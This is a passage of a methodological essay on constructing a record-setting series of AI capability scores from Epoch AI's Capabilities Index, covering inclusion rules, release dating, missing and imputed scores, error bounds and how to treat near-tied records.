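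It is better to include models based on who could use them on a given date than on whether they were labeled previews. A developer may change a preview before the final release, which is a reason to exclude previews, but the label is a poor guide to access. Epoch's version table lists Gemini 3 Pro only as a preview, though customers could use it through the API from 18 November 2025. Without it, the running maximum would have stayed at GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 until 11 December instead of rising to 153.1. Claude Mythos Preview had the same label, but hardly anyone could use it.

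### When two versions are one model

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark, even when the scores come from different providers (the companies that run the model for users), but it treats versions with different release dates as separate models. For example, it counts the GPT-4o of May 2024 and the GPT-4o of August 2024 as two models.

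Merging versions of a model released on different dates can produce a set of scores that no single version achieved. For example, a spring version might score 80% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and an autumn version 60% and 70%. Taking the higher score in each subject gives the merged entry 80% and 70%. If that entry keeps the spring date, the series shows the 70% coding score in spring, although no version reached it until autumn.

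Something similar may have happened with Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI's earlier trend analysis has one entry for it, with a score of 132.32 and a date of 24 May 2024. The Epoch AI table of September 2026 has two: a version of 14 May 2024 with 127.17 and a version of 24 September 2024 with 132.69. The single entry's score is so close to the September version's that it probably came mostly from September results. The split changes the running maximum for most of that summer:

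| From | Running maximum, earlier table | Running maximum, September 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o, 128.33 | GPT-4o, 128.80 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.32 | GPT-4o, 128.80 |
| 20 June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.32 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.43 | o1-mini, 136.64 |

In Epoch's separate series for non-reasoning models, the split moves Gemini's record from 24 May to 24 September. In the overall series that record disappears, because OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher 12 days before the September version came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record model, which it could not be while a score of 132.32 was dated to May. The overall series also passes 132 points 111 days later.

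The analysis that used the single entry estimated that ECI growth sped up on 8 April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A high score dated less than seven weeks after that break might have pulled the estimate earlier, but nothing in the analysis shows that it did. The 90% range for the date of the break was wide, from March 2023 to August 2024, and many other records influenced the fit. Finding out would require refitting the same data with the two versions separated.

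Epoch AI's own data do not follow the same-day rule perfectly. Its version table lists one shared score for the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview of 5 June 2025 and the general release of 17 June. Sharing a score is harmless if Google DeepMind changed nothing important between the two releases, but the rule should then specify which date the shared entry gets, and the natural choice is the first day of public access.

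### Expensive versions, tools and fine-tunes

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models. These versions cost much more to run and usually score higher. In Epoch AI's September table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71 points and GPT-5.5 has 158.67, a difference of 3.04. The ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so this difference equals 3.04 / 14 × 12, or 2.6 months of progress. For GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) and GPT-5.4 (156.49), the difference of 2.06 points equals 1.8 months.

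The actual delay from excluding Pro versions depends on what other developers release. The series passes 160 points on 23 April 2026 with Pro versions and on 9 June without them, 47 days later. The two series are the same from then on, because Claude Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 Pro. Five of the 13 record models since reasoning models arrived are Pro versions. If the forecaster removes them, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 become record models, and the total falls to 11.

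The case for counting Pro versions is that anyone willing to pay can use them, and a well-funded attacker will. Someone forecasting cheap, large-scale fraud should leave them out, because fraudsters would have to pay for every request. The rule should set a price limit rather than go by the name "Pro", because Gemini 3 Pro is Google DeepMind's main model. The same limit should apply to effort settings, because it would be inconsistent to exclude GPT-5.5 Pro as too expensive but accept another model's most expensive setting.

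When a model sets a record using tools or a scaffold, it can be unclear whether the record belongs to the model or to the software around it. Counting a model with the tools its developer supplies is reasonable, because that is what customers get. Epoch's version table partly does this by grouping web app and API results for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. By contrast, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician has its own entry, which is marked unreleased and has no ECI score.

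A model run with a purpose-built scaffold should get a separate entry, dated to the release of the model or the scaffold, whichever came later. If a developer releases a model in January, and in June somebody publishes a scaffold that raises the model's hacking score from 40% to 60%, the 60% score should enter the series in June because nobody had that system in January.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a particular purpose. Epoch's version table includes many fine-tunes, such as Nous Research's version of Llama 3-70B, but most have no ECI score. Stable Beluga 2, Stability AI's fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2-70B, has a score of 116.8, compared with 113.6 for Meta's model, which came out two days earlier. The error ranges overlap, so the gain could be noise, and neither model was near the record.

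Models fine-tuned by outsiders have mattered little to the general series, because most are built on downloadable models, which trail the frontier. They matter more in a series limited to downloadable models. They matter most in a series for a single dangerous skill, which should count them because a modest general model with the right extra training could score highest. A developer's own tuned version need not count separately. Epoch, for example, gives Meta's base Llama 3-70B and its instruction-tuned version one score, which makes sense because Meta released them together under one name.

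### Minimum scores and the starting date

Epoch AI includes a model in the fit only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. This requirement is sound because an estimate based only on scores near the floor or ceiling would be very uncertain. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1.

Epoch's rule that a model must have a minimum number of usable scores can exclude a model because its scores are too high. Suppose a new model takes eight tests and scores above 95% on five and between 50% and 70% on the other three. Scores above 95% don't count as usable, so the model has only three usable scores and Epoch drops it. An older model that scores 85% on the first five tests and 30% on the other three has eight usable scores, so it stays in.

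On the fitted curves, a model should pass 90% on ARC-AGI at an ECI of 145.4 + ln(9)/0.21, or about 156, and on WeirdML at about 173. Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, should be above 90% on ARC-AGI, so that score would not count towards the four it needs. It has an ECI, so it must have had enough usable scores on other tests. Models above 173 would lose WeirdML too, and later models will keep needing harder tests to qualify. A forecaster who adopts Epoch's minimum should keep models that don't meet it on the list, marked as unscored, because deleting them would hide the gap.

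Epoch AI also leaves out all models from before 2023, since few benchmark scores exist for them. That can create false records at the start of a series. If the forecaster takes the running maximum of the September table, the first record models are Meta's LLaMA models of 24 February 2023, the best of which scores 109.7. But Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which relaxed the rules for old models, gives GPT-3.5, dated March 2022, a score of 118.6, so the LLaMA models lead only because the table starts too late. Epoch AI avoids the problem in its history of record holders by starting with GPT-4, which it thinks probably beat every earlier model.

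### Fitting the rules to the question

Most of these choices follow once the forecaster has decided what the series is supposed to measure:

| Choice | What exists | What the public can use | What anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | First known use, including internal use | First day of public access | First day the weights are public |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
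| Safeguards | Score the model without them | Score the model with them | Score the model without them |
| Costly versions | Count | Count up to a stated price | Count if the hardware is affordable |
| Outsiders' fine-tunes | Count | Count if public | Count |
| Main weakness | Secret models are missing | Misses dangers inside developers | Trails the best models by months |

Someone forecasting attacks by ordinary criminals would normally use the series of public models, and add the series of downloadable models if safeguards on hosted models work well enough to push criminals towards models without them. Forecasting theft of weights or misuse by a developer's own staff requires the series of all existing models, however incomplete it is. Drawing more than one series is better than drawing a single series that mixes these rules, such as one that counts restricted models only when they happen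 to have scores.

The statement below is for a public-access series. For either of the other two series, a forecaster would need to change the rules on access, dates, safeguards, price and fine-tunes to match the table. A series of downloadable models also needs a different starting point, because GPT-4's weights are not public.

1. The series counts any AI model, from any developer, that the public can use, free or paid, through an API, an app or a download. Internal models and models open only to selected organisations go on a separate list, with their dates and any scores.
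2. Each model enters on the first day the public could use it. Announcement dates and dates in version names do not count.
3. Scores reflect what a user would get, including refusals and answers from a substitute model.
4. Versions with different release dates are separate models, unless the developer states that nothing but the label changed. A merged entry takes the earliest date of public access.
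5. Previews count if they meet the first rule.
6. Costly versions and settings count up to a stated price per task. The published table marks them, so that readers can remove them.
7. Fine-tunes count as separate models if they are public.
8. Tools that come with the product count. A model with any other scaffold is a separate entry, dated to the later of the two releases.
9. A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to get a position in the series. A model with fewer stays on the list as unscored.
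10. The series starts with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.
11. Whoever changes a rule records the date and the reason, and recomputes the whole series under the new rule.

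## Handling missing scores and late tests

A model can meet every inclusion rule and still not affect the series because it has no usable score. In the table of model versions that Epoch AI published with its history of record holders, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy is listed with a date of 10 July 2025 but no ECI. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview has no ECI either. Most of the other entries without an ECI are small or old models that could not have set a record, so their absence doesn't change the series, but some of the strongest models are also the hardest to test.

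### Why scores go missing

Testers normally send their questions through an API, but some leading models have been released without one. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that Grok 4 Heavy had no API, and that the version on xAI's website searched the web so readily that it often found published solutions to the test problems. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had no API either, so Epoch staff ran all of FrontierMath by hand in the app, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Testing by hand takes a lot of work for even one family of benchmarks, and an ECI needs at least four scores.

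Scores from tests run by hand can be reliable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in the web app and six when Epoch repeated the test through a new API, though not all the same ones. Across both runs it solved eight problems (17%). A series should not compare that combined figure with other models' single runs.

Cost is another obstacle. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Epoch AI leaves the most expensive benchmarks to outside teams and prioritizes leading releases from the main laboratories. Prioritizing these releases suits a running maximum, because a weak model's score would not change it. But if a small company unexpectedly took the lead, its score might be delayed.

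A benchmark may no longer be maintained or reported by the time a model is released. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) notes that some leaderboards are rarely updated or no longer maintained. A series built on such a leaderboard stays flat after the last update, however good later models are. Developers also switch to newer tests. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* examined the main results tables for four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. None of the tables included the 2024 or 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and two used the 2026 edition instead.

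A model can also be released before the benchmark that would show its strength. Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. The large gap between the two models in building exploits became clear only after newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

### Results that developers leave out

The audit of the four Chinese models also shows that the gaps are not random. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the developers' main tables for results on seven tests of coding and agent work and seven tests of how well models use information at different places in a long text. The tables had 20 of the 28 possible results for coding and agent work, and none of the 28 for long texts. A statistical method that treats results as missing by chance therefore starts from a false assumption, though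 the gaps do not prove that the missing results were bad.

The selective reporting that *GardenBench* (2026) warns about can create a false record. Suppose a model's results on eight benchmarks, taken one at a time, imply capabilities of 146, 147, 148, 149, 151, 152, 153 and 154, which average 150. If the developer publishes only the best four, the average rises to 152.5, and the model may wrongly set a new record.

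Meta's 2025 Llama 4 models are a more extreme case. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This causes the same problem as merging versions of a model, but it would have made little difference to the general series because Llama 4 Maverick's ECI was more than 11 points below the record at the time.

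*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a survey of the public evaluation record, found that few results come from more than one source, and that when they do, the sources often disagree. Benchmarks with results only from developers were most common among agent tests (15.1%) and general tests (12.5%), and rare among safety tests (0.8%).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs of this bias in Epoch's data. It separated benchmarks on which a leading developer had published at least one result from the rest, then estimated the models' capabilities from each group. The differences were not much larger than random splits would produce, so the test gave no statistically significant evidence of selective reporting or of training aimed at particular benchmarks. However, the test is weak. A single published result puts a benchmark in the first group for every model, so the comparison could easily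 miss a company that held back one bad score.

Missing results can also make the series too low for dangerous skills. If a developer publishes no hacking result and outsiders cannot run the test, the model is left out of the series. Published results may be too low as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests varied considerably. It also suggests that readers may need more detail on elicitation, the effort testers made to get the model's best performance, to judge whether a result is close to what the model can do.

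| Reason for the gap | Models most affected | Usual effect on the running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No API | Expensive versions near the top | Too low |
| High cost of testing | Expensive models and those from small companies | Too low if one of them leads |
| Late tests | The newest models | Too low at the recent end |
| Benchmark no longer maintained | All later models | Flat after the last update |
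| Developer publishes only good results | Models with few outside tests | Too high |
| Developer publishes nothing on a skill | Models that outsiders cannot test | Too low for that skill |

### The arithmetic of a missed record

Suppose that an untested model would have scored y. From its release date, the series is too low by y − M(t), as long as that difference is positive. The gap shrinks whenever a tested model sets a new record, and closes when one scores at least y. In this invented case, every score is exact and nobody tests model X:

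| From | Event | Measured series | Series with X | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | W scores 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 April | X comes out and would score 66 | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| 15 May | Y scores 63 | 63 | 66 | 3 |
| 20 July | Z scores 68 | 68 | 68 | 0 |

The series is six points too low for 35 days and three points too low for another 66. The effect on a forecast depends on the threshold. The series reaches a 62-point threshold 35 days late and a 65-point threshold 101 days late. The date for a 67-point threshold is correct, because X would not have reached it.

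Leaving out X's score also changes the list of record models. Y is wrongly included, and Z appears to beat the record by five points instead of two. If somebody tests X in September, the forecaster should enter its score on 10 April, when people could first use it, and recompute everything after that date.

The early Mythos Preview shows how a missing score can affect a series that covers all existing models, including internal ones. Nobody has placed it on the public scale, so the figures here assume, purely for illustration, that it matched Claude Fable 5, a later model of the same class. On the scores in Epoch AI's September table, the series would be 6.3 points too low from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. The gap would fall to 3.9 points when GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March, and to 0.8 points with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. It would close after 105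 days, with Fable 5 on 9 June.

### The most recent months

Late tests make the most recent values in any series provisional. A model released two years ago that still has no score will probably never get one, but a model released last week may still get one. Until the late scores arrive, the most recent values tend to be too low.

Epoch's tables show how much the delay varies. The version table, which came out around the Bogaart and colleagues newsletter of 8 July 2026, had an ECI for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, but not for Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, released on 2 April. Gemma had one by the table of 1 September, so its wait was between 75 days, counted to GLM-5.2's release, and 152 days. MiniMax-M3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, both from early June, also gained an ECI between the two tables. None of these three late-scored models was within 14 points of the record.

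A forecaster should therefore measure the delay among strong models from large developers, because testers evaluate those first. Including all models would overstate the delay for the strongest ones. The reason a score appeared also matters. ChatGLM2-6B, a small model from June 2023, gained an ECI score between the same two tables, presumably because Epoch widened its data, so counting it as a three-year testing delay would be misleading.

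To measure delays, the forecaster saves a copy of the table every week and notes when each model first gets a score. Models that never get one must stay in the count. Suppose 20 models came out at least 90 days ago. Twelve got a score within 30 days, four more did within 90 days, and four still have none. The share with scores is then 60% at 30 days and 80% at 90 days. Leaving out the four unscored models would raise those shares to 75% and 100%, making the recent series look more complete than it is. A reasonable rule is to mark the recent part of the series as provisional, going back to the age at which nine in ten comparable models have scores. If the share never gets that high, the forecaster should name the missing models instead of waiting for their scores.

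The saved copies also allow a numerical correction. For each of several past dates, the forecaster computes the running maximum twice, once with only the models that had a score on that date and once with every model released by then that has a score now. Both calculations use today's scores, so revisions to old scores do not count as testing delay. The difference between the two maximums is the shortfall that late tests caused.

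Suppose the shortfalls on ten past dates were 0, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2 points. The average is one point, so if the series stands at 165 today, the corrected estimate is 166. The forecaster repeats the calculation with shortfalls measured 30, 60 and 90 days after each date, and the correction normally shrinks as the dates get older. Epidemiologists correct recent case counts for late reports in much the same way.

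The corrections behind the average were uneven, since six of the ten dates needed none and one needed four points. The published series should therefore show the measured value, the corrected value and the range of past shortfalls. The correction also assumes that testers are about as quick as before. If developers start withholding their best models from testers for longer, a correction based on past delays will be too small.

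### Using only the scores that exist

The strictest way to handle missing scores is to use a fully tested panel, which includes only models with a score on every benchmark in a fixed set. This makes the models easy to compare without estimating any missing scores. But few models qualify. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In the largest complete groups they examined, 42 models had scores on the same four benchmarks, 11 on the same seven, and only six on the same 13. A panel would also exclude models that are hard to test, including some that may have been the most capable at the time. It is therefore more useful as a check on the main series than as a replacement for it.

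The ECI instead estimates capability from whatever scores a model has, using the item response model to allow for each test's difficulty. This keeps many more models. It works well if, among models with similar scores on other tests, those missing a score would have done about as well as those that have it. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeated its analysis on 100 random selections of the data, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale (95% range 0.43 to 0.64), compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. Random gaps therefore do little harm on average, but gaps are not random when a developer withholds bad results.

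This is the best default for most series. It cannot help with a model that has no scores, and its results are much less reliable for a model with four scores than for one with twenty.

### Filling in missing scores

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so we can estimate a model's missing scores from its known ones. Statisticians call this imputation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool for it, BenchPress, and found that two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation among models on benchmarks the models had in common. The first number roughly measured general capability, and the second separated models by the kind of task they did well.

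BenchPress first converts each percentage s to ln(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It then measures each result in standard deviations from that benchmark's average. Its prediction for model m on benchmark b is

prediction = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The offsets account for how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The u's describe the model, the v's describe the benchmark, and their products correct for models that are unusually good or bad at that kind of task. Suppose the average and the benchmark's offset are both zero, the model's offset is 0.8 and the correction is 0.2. The prediction is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, or one standard deviation above average. If the converted scale has an average of 0, which corresponds to 50%, and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted score is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%.

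To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. In a harder test, closer to a forecaster's problem, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only five of each model's own scores and a table from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points. Some regression methods did about as well but left 14% to 26% of the gaps unfilled.

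These results are good for deciding whether a test is worth running, but less reassuring for a running maximum, because half of the errors are larger than the median and records are often close. On Epoch's fitted curves, an error of 4.6 points in a score near 50% corresponds to about 0.9 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 2.3 on WeirdML. Near 90%, the same error corresponds to about 2.4 and 6.4 ECI points. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the 12 record models after o1-mini beat the previous record by a median of 2.2 points.

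Record models are also hard to predict. BenchPress is more reliable when the table contains similar models, and a model that has just moved ahead of all others may have no close match. Prediction is harder still on the newest benchmarks because few models have taken them. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) gives an example from tests of MatrixFormer, a neural network for filling in tables. The tests held out about a tenth of the models at a time and used up to 15 scores from each to predict its others. On one benchmark, only two of the models not held out had scores, and a held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. For that held-out group, the error of a rival method, kernel ridge regression, rose to 1.41 standard deviations, against 0.72 for MatrixFormer.

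Predictions from averages can miss detail in individual answers. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes using models' saved answers to individual questions, even if different models answered different questions. Another approach is to run only part of a benchmark. One method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe keeps 3% of the questions across six benchmarks. For a model like Grok 4 Heavy, a small test by hand would be more useful than a prediction from other models' results, because it would measure the model itself.

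### When a guess looks like a measurement

Filled-in scores can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose each real score measures a model's capability to within six points, with independent errors. Four scores together measure it to within three points (6/√4). If the forecaster fills in 20 more and treats all 24 as real, the apparent error falls to 1.2 points (6/√24), even though the added scores contain no new information about the model. BenchPress avoids this by giving each prediction a 90% interval, but the interval is lost if someone copies only the central number into another table.

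An estimated score can also set a record. On 7 April 2026, before METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours, using a line that related capability scores to time horizons. The line accounted for 97.7% of the variation among 14 reasoning models, but METR had already tested those models, and Mythos was beyond their range. Donahue clearly labelled the figure as an estimate. In a table without that label, it would have beaten Claude Opus 4.6's record of about 12 hours, itself very uncertain, by a third. Adding the 16 hours to a capability index would then count the same evidence twice, because the estimate was derived from capability scores.

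Hubs do not always make clear what a score measures. Epoch AI's version table repeats a model's ECI in every row for that model, so GPT-5.5 has 158.63 both with no thinking and at its highest effort. That score is based on GPT-5.5's best results across settings, so a reader who copied only the no-thinking row would record a score that nobody had measured for that setting.

### Lower and upper bounds

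If an untested model might have had the highest score at the time, the forecaster can report two series: a lower one that uses only measured scores, and an upper one that gives each untested model the highest score that seems plausible. The only certain upper limit on a single benchmark is 100%, which is too high to be useful, so the forecaster has to state the assumption behind the plausible score.

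Grok 4 Heavy is an example of a missing score. The standard Grok 4 has an ECI of 146.9 in the September table, and the record when Heavy came out on 10 July 2025 was o3-pro's 147.5. OpenAI's five Pro versions in the same table scored between 0.3 and 3.0 points above their standard versions. If Heavy gained as much, its ECI would be between 147.2 and 149.95. The lower end would not have been a record, but the upper end would have raised the series by 2.4 points for 28 days, until GPT-5 reached 150 on 7 August. The series for that period is therefore best reported as a range from 147.5 to 149.95, before allowing for noise in the measured scores. It crossed 148 on either 10 July or 7 August.

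This assumes that xAI's parallel agents bring the same gain as OpenAI's Pro versions, which may be wrong, but readers can see the assumption and replace it. Bounds also show which missing scores are worth pursuing. A missing score for a small model doesn't matter. With the same assumed gain, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could have reached about 148.9, up from 145.8 for the standard version, so testing it would matter less than testing Grok 4 Heavy.

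The rules for a public series should therefore also require a flag on any record set by an imputed score. The main line should use only measured scores, and a dashed line can show what the estimates would add. For every model, the table should give the number of real benchmark scores, the date of the first one, and whether the value is measured, imputed or missing. If an imputed value would set a record, its row should also give the imputation method, the estimate's range, and the model that would otherwise hold the record. Once a real score arrives, it should replace the estimate even if it is lower, and the old estimate should stay in a separate column so readers can check how accurate the estimates have been.

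## Computing the series and treating near-ties

Once each counted model has a score, or a note that it has none, computing the running maximum takes only a few lines of code. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers its data as a CSV file and through a Python library, which comes with an example script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time. A forecaster who writes the script from scratch can follow these steps:

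1. Keep the models that meet the inclusion rules and have a measured score. Put the others on the unscored list.
2. Sort the remaining models by release date, oldest first.
3. Where several models share a date, find the highest score of that day.
4. Go through the dates in order. If the day's highest score beats the running maximum so far, it becomes the new running maximum. Otherwise the old value stays.
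5. Mark a model as a record model if it has the day's highest score and that score beats every score from earlier dates. If two models share exactly that score, mark both.
6. Keep the developer and the error range next to every score, including scores that set no record.

Here are ten rows from Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The table includes other models from these six months, but none would change the result.

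| Release date | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% range | Running maximum | Record model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | none (anchor) | 150.00 | yes |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 150.29 | yes |
| 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 149.63 | 148.55–150.84 | 150.29 | no |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 153.06 | yes |
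| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.97 | 148.00–152.68 | 153.06 | no |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.31 | 151.68–155.05 | 155.07 | no |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 155.07 | yes |
| 17 Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google DeepMind | 151.73 | 150.48–153.35 | 155.07 | no |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 154.98 | 153.30–156.55 | 156.22 | no |
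| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 156.22 | yes |

GPT-5 counts as a record because it beat the earlier maximum, o3-pro's 147.51.

The rule for shared dates affects how many models count as records. GPT-5.2 scored above Gemini 3 Pro, so a script that reads GPT-5.2's row before the row for GPT-5.2 Pro, released the same day, will mark GPT-5.2 as a record model that led for zero days. The same can happen with o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each of which came out on the same day as a stronger OpenAI model. If the script read all five weaker models first, it would count 18 reasoning-model records instead of 13. The running maximum at the end of each day would not change, but a straight line fitted to the records would rise by 14.0 points a year instead of 14.2.

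Many scripts drop rows with missing values. Doing so here would remove GPT-5, whose error range is blank, and leave the series at 147.51 for another 61 days.

Each refit by Epoch AI can also change old scores, so the forecaster should recompute the whole series each time instead of adding new models to the old list. In Epoch's table from about July 2026, the highest score was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July and has 161.59 in the September table, so adding that score to the July list would produce a false new maximum. In the September table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71 and Claude Fable 5 has 162.48, both higher than Opus 5.

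### Four forms of the series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each of its four capability measures in four ways to check whether its conclusions depended on the choice. At least the main conclusion, that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, did not. Each form is still suited to a different question, and a forecaster who confuses them can get a threshold date wrong by weeks.

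The default form has one point for each record model and no points between records. It estimates how capable a model is on the day it takes the lead. An ordinary straight-line fit counts each record equally, so periods with more records have more influence. In the September table, three records fall in the first 200 days of the reasoning-model era and six in the last 203, so the later period gets twice the weight.

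The second form uses the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, excluding minor variants. It estimates the level of these companies' main products, which can fall, so it is not a running maximum. In the worked example it would include GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, though neither set a record. A company that numbers its releases more often gets more points, and someone has to decide whether a Pro version is a minor variant. This form also misses any other company that takes the lead.

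The daily maximum is the running maximum M(t) evaluated for every day. It estimates the capability of the best model people could use on a given date. On 1 November 2025 it was 150.29, the score of GPT-5 Pro. Every day has equal weight, so GPT-4's lead of almost a year counts far more than a lead of two weeks.

More frequent records raise the daily maximum even if the underlying trend stays the same, because the best available model is newer on average. Reasoning-model records came about every 66 days up to GPT-5 and every 44 days after it. With even spacing, the average age of the leading model falls from 33 days to 22. On a trend of 14 points a year, that 11-day difference raises the average daily maximum by 0.4 points, which a forecaster could mistake for faster progress.

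The last form joins each record to the next with a straight line and reads off a value for every day. On 1 November 2025, 25 days into the 42 between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this gives

150.29 + (25/42) × (153.06 − 150.29) = 151.94.

Epoch AI interpolates between records to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. If an extra record falls on the line between two others, the interpolated values do not change. But no model available on 1 November scored the interpolated 151.94, and nobody could have calculated that figure before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The interpolated series also ends at the latest record. It is useful for studying the pace of past progress, but the daily maximum is the right form for showing when a capability became available.

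### Why a line through the records lies above the daily maximum

A trend line fitted to record models keeps rising between releases, while the daily maximum stays flat. Suppose that every record lies exactly on a line that rises by b points a day, and that the latest record came out on day T. On a later day t, before the next record, the line is

b(t − T)

points above the daily maximum. This gap is zero on the release day and grows until the next record closes it. If records come g days apart, its average is bg/2.

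The 13 reasoning-model records in the September table run from o1-mini on 12 September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The 12 gaps between them span 635 days and average about 53 days each. At 14 points a year, the line rises 2.0 points in 53 days. If the records were equally spaced, the line would be 1.0 point above the daily maximum on average, which equals about 26 days of progress.

The real gaps between records ranged from 16 to 104 days. Uneven spacing makes the average larger, because more days fall inside the long gaps. The average becomes b times the sum of the squared gaps, divided by twice the sum of the gaps, which comes to 1.2 points, or 32 days. However, the records don't lie exactly on the line, and over the same 635 days Epoch AI's fitted trend was on average 1.1 points above the daily maximum.

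The delay varies a lot between thresholds. Epoch's trend reached 152 points in late September 2025, but no model did until Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, almost eight weeks later. At 155 points there was no delay, because GPT-5.2 Pro came out just as the trend reached that score. The daily maximum can also stay above the trend, as it did for about six weeks after o1 exceeded it by more than 1.5 points.

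A forecaster who extends a line through the records should therefore add about four weeks to the date the line reaches a threshold, or use a trend fitted to the daily maximum. Doing both would count the delay twice. Similarly, Epoch's range around its trend shows where the next record model is likely to score if it comes out on a given date, not what the best model available on that date will score.

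A growing gap at the end of the series is not enough to show a slowdown. On 1 September 2026, the trend was at 165.2 and the running maximum was still Fable 5's 162.48, a gap of 2.7 points. Fable 5 had held the record for 84 days by then. That was a long time, but two records at the start of the reasoning-model era lasted longer, at 96 and 104 days.

### When a lead is too small to call

Epoch AI sets no minimum margin for a new record, so GPT-5 Pro became a record model by beating GPT-5 by 0.29 points. Epoch AI acknowledges that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

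Small leads can also reverse when the data change. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch's table from about July had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.48 to 161.71. Whether Anthropic had retaken the lead depended on the data vintage, meaning the version of the dataset someone downloaded.

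The simplest remedy is a minimum margin. If a model must beat the current leader by at least one point to replace it, GPT-5 Pro never leads, and GPT-5 leads for 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro is released. The rule has to compare each model with the last accepted leader, not the latest release. Otherwise, a series of models that each gained 0.9 points would never produce a new leader, however large their total gain.

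A margin is easy to explain, but it is the same for well-measured and badly measured models. GPT-5.3 Codex clears a one-point margin over GPT-5.2 Pro, leading by 1.15 points, even though its 90% range is almost six points wide.

A rule that requires a stated probability of leading takes the precision of the scores into account. For example, Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so GPT-5 Pro's range of 148.88 to 152.47 puts its lead over GPT-5 between −1.12 and +2.47 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that GPT-5 Pro is ahead is about 60%. It therefore takes the lead if the rule requires a probability above 50%, but not if it requires 90%.

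Two models are harder to compare when both have error ranges. If their errors are independent, Fable 5 has a 61% chance of being ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. But some errors, such as an error in the distance between the anchors, move both scores together and largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, the chance rises to 70%. Counting wins across Epoch's repeated fits would avoid having to guess the correlation, but the published ranges alone aren't enough to do this.

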